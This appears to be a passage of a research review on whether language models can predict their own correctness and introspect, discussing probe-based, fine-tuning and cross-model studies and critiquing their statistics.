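If a model has useful information about itself but does not report it when asked, training might teach it to. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own answers and each other's answers to MMLU questions were right. If the models had privileged access to information about themselves, each should have been better at predicting its own correctness.

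When the models could read the answers, Qwen predicted both its own results and Llama's better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5 percent of the questions right and Llama got 78.3 percent. A model that knows the correct answer can recognise a mistake in its own answer or another model's.

The researchers then removed the answers, so the models had to predict success from the question alone. Llama predicted its own results correctly 77.6 percent of the time, and Qwen reached 78.2 percent on the same task. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether they will answer correctly.

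The two percentages only weakly support this conclusion. Llama got 78.3 percent of the questions right, so always predicting success would have been right about as often as either trained model. The figures therefore don't show that either model learned to tell easy questions from hard ones, which a model must do before it can show any advantage in predicting itself. The AUROC would be more informative, because always predicting success gives an AUROC of only 0.5.

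Xiao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that much of this skill transfers between models. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models, including itself. It judged its own answers correctly 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 81.4 percent for a version trained only on its own answers. Its AUROC was also higher, at 0.867 compared with 0.835.

The combined training included eight times as many examples, which may account for the improvement. The combined version also judged Phi-3-mini's answers correctly 80.0 percent of the time, although none of them were in its training data, compared with 78.7 percent for a version trained specifically on Phi-3-mini. Training on many examples of right and wrong answers was evidently more useful here than training on the particular model being judged.

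The identity of the model still mattered somewhat. One version saw only the question, the chosen option and the name of the model that had answered. Removing the name lowered its accuracy from 78.9 to 76.3 percent. This version had learned something about particular models, but it had learned it from their records, which any observer could study.

### Signals inside the model before it answers

Researchers can also bypass a model's statements and look for information in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In an early example, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question before answering it, which they called P(IK). For each training question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the share that were right as the training target.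 They tried both adding a separate output for the estimate and having the model state a percentage. They had hoped that stated percentages would work much better on new kinds of questions, but did not see a large benefit.

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a similar signal with a linear probe, a simple program that makes a prediction from a weighted sum of activations. They recorded the activations of six models immediately after each model had read a question, then let it answer. The probe needs only two averages: μ_right, the average activations before right answers, and μ_wrong, the average before wrong ones. The difference between them gives a direction:

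w = μ_right − μ_wrong

If h is the model's activations for a new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages, the score for that question is

score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

A higher score means the activations look more like those that came before right answers. The researchers trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on other trivia and five other kinds of question. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and a predictor trained only on the text of the questions. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models.

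| Questions | Stated confidence | Text of the question | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The probe predicted success better than stated confidence did on everything except the word problems, where no method worked well. It also transferred to new factual topics better than the predictor that used only the text. Some individual models were exceptions. For example, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 on simple arithmetic, higher than the probe's 0.84.

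The comparison with stated confidence is somewhat unfair, because the probe learned from thousands of graded answers and the models had no such training. A signal in a model's activations also may not be specific to that model. The activations could just encode how obscure a city is, which would help predict any model's accuracy.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) compared how well a model's success can be predicted from its own activations and from another model's. The study used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On the full sets, another model's activations usually predicted success about as well as the model's own.

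But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems. One model's chance of success is therefore usually a good guide to another's, which could hide any privileged information a model has about itself. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that only one of the two models got right, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none on mathematics. The factual advantage was statistically significant for every model and every set of factual questions.

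Choosing only these questions puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage. If they contain a signal that the other model will succeed, that signal now leads to wrong predictions. This effect may account for some of the 5 percent, but the effect would still mean that activations contain information about a particular model's success.

The results also help explain why Xiao and colleagues' findings differ. A small advantage on the fifth of questions where models differ will barely show in an average over all questions. It may still matter to someone choosing between two models, because the choice makes a difference only when one is right and the other is wrong.

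### Predicting an answer and predicting a score

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) presents the main evidence that models can learn to report on themselves. The researchers asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even or odd. The models did poorly before training. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a different model on the same kind of information about that model.

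Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model further to change its behaviour, without telling it how its answers had changed, and its predictions followed the new behaviour.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the objection that a model might predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, without any introspection. The experiment in which a model's predictions changed along with its behaviour makes this less likely but does not rule it out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides further evidence of an advantage. Models' explanations of their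 own answers helped others predict their behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did.

Binder and colleagues found that models could predict simple properties of their own short answers but struggled to predict features of longer outputs, such as stories. Predicting a score is also a different task, because a model may correctly predict that it will choose option B without being able to determine whether B is right. If it could determine that B was wrong, it would presumably choose another option.

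Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with four newer models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting its answers to single prompts rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2 to 70.2 percent. But the models' predictions of how often they would do something across many situations hardly improved. For Llama, the average correlation of plain self-reports rose from 0.18 to 0.19.

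The researchers also trained models directly on how often they answered "yes" to various kinds of question. The models learned to predict a related tendency in new categories, but the training also changed their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama-3.3-70B partly described its old behaviour after training, although their table shows a closer fit to its new behaviour (0.93) than to the old (0.74). The training did not consistently improve the models' predictions of their accuracy on MMLU subjects.

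Their proposed explanation is that a model's activations contain information about its answer to the prompt it is processing, so training can teach it to report that information. The activations for any one prompt need not contain information about how often the model succeeds at chemistry in general. The model could learn that rate as a fact, as it might learn a city's population, but this would not help it judge its ability in other subjects, and the rate would become outdated when the model changed.

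### How a signal can fail to reach an estimate

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows a model failing to report information that its activations contain. The researchers gave versions of OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, artificially disturbed the activations for one of them, and asked which one had been disturbed. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

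The disturbance was far stronger than anything a model would normally encounter and had nothing to do with expertise. But the experiment shows why a probe's success does not establish what a model can report. Even before the network was trained, when its weights were random, the probe found the sentence 37.2 percent of the time. Information can be present in activations simply because of how the network passes numbers along, and the model may be unable to use it in an answer.

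Something similar could happen when a model estimates its score. Its activations may contain a signal that it is unlikely to know a particular answer, while the number it gives depends mostly on how people write about AI and difficult questions. To give a good estimate out of ten, the model would have to use the signal for each question, combine the results and convert them into a number. If any of these steps failed, the estimate would be superficial even if its activations contained better information.

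If every model predicted a typical AI model's score as its own, a weak model would overestimate itself and a strong one would underestimate itself, even if both judged the questions equally well. If they also predicted an expert's score correctly, the weak model would place itself too high relative to the expert, and the strong one too low.

The signal sometimes affects what a model writes. Cencerrado and colleagues found that when models answered "I don't know" without having been offered that option, their activations tended to score especially low on the probe. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, the fully pretrained model identified the disturbed sentence 89.6 percent of the time without any training specifically for that task, but only 37.7 percent of the time when the researchers introduced the disturbance at a later stage of the model's processing.
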